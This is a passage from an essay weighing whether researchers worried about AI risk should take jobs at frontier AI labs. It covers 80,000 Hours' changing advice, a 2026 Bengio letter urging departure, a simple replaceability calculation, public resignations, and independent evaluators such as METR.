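The same disagreement arises whenever a person who fears AI is offered a job at a frontier lab. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, spent years encouraging such people to consider these jobs. In a 2017 interview on its podcast, Amodei discussed how to become an AI researcher. He said that OpenAI's safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join, so one more recruit would have made a big difference.

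80,000 Hours became more guarded in its advice as the labs grew. Its guide to working at leading AI companies came to call these jobs an important option for some people, but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. In 2024, after former employees accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, the charity limited the OpenAI jobs it advertised to direct safety work and information security. It kept those listings because it still thought they were good opportunities to do important work, whatever one thought of OpenAI.

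Bengio (2026) went much further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026 and addressed to the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, which let him go on doing the work he loved, and said he could not keep it up after ChatGPT's release.

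His confession is a warning to people inside the labs, since anyone who likes the work and owns shares in the company has strong motives to believe that staying is the responsible choice. But it doesn't show that they are wrong. People who leave can also be biased, because they may want a clear conscience.

### What happens when a worried researcher stays away

The two sides disagree mainly about who would take the job instead. Suppose that the researcher's work would bring dangerous AI forward by P hours, and that her caution would gain the equivalent of S hours of preparation, for example by getting a risky model tested properly. If she refuses, the lab fills the post with probability q. It hires someone equally able but unworried, who adds the same progress and no caution. Compared with refusing, taking the job then gains

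S − (1 − q) × P

hours. Say P is 10 and S is 3. If the lab would almost certainly replace her, with q at 0.9, she gains 3 − 1 = 2 hours by joining. If the chance is only even, she loses 2 hours, because half of the progress she adds would not otherwise have happened. She should also subtract whatever good she could have done elsewhere. With q at 0.9, she should turn the job down if she could gain more than 2 hours by working for an independent evaluator.

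These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. People who think labs can always find another recruit will want researchers who worry about AI risk to join, because they fear an unworried replacement more than the progress a worried researcher adds. Others will want them to stay away, because they think good researchers are scarce or that a worried employee changes little.

How easily a lab can replace someone probably varies a great deal between jobs. OpenAI's founders were willing to raise salaries by $100,000 in 2015 because they thought few people could do the work. Labs now have far more applicants, and AI does more of their research, so losing one engineer would probably matter less to most of them. A safety job can also advance AI capabilities more than it seems to, as happened with the safety researchers who developed RLHF and the scaling laws.

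It is harder to know how much a worried employee's caution is worth. OpenAI apparently didn't heed its employees' warnings before the hacking, and in 2023 most of its staff, including safety researchers, sided with Altman against the board. But researchers inside the labs can test models that outsiders never see, and people like Hubinger can tell the public how far their employers are from a solution. The statement by more than a thousand employees also wouldn't exist if every worried person had stayed away.

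Coxon's resignation shows that insiders can also have influence by leaving publicly. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Siddiqui lists the resignations among the reasons for OpenAI's more cautious mood that week. His warning carried weight because he had done the work himself. But the chance to resign publicly is a poor reason to take a job, since the public will probably pay less attention to the tenth resignation than to the first.

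Leaving also has a different effect if many people do it together. A lab can replace one researcher but could not quickly replace hundreds, so a mass departure might slow it down considerably. But the people who remained would be less worried about AI risk on average, and companies abroad would lose nothing. 80,000 Hours was advising individuals, for whom the main concern is who would replace them, while Bengio was writing to a whole generation of researchers, so both could be right. Jaan Tallinn had conceded much the same point about Anthropic's investors.

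Joe Benton took a position between the two when he left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. Amodei gave METR as his example of an organisation that could supply embedded evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access could see much of what a safety researcher sees without adding to the company's progress or owning its shares. For now, though, companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and no American law stops a company from sending them away.
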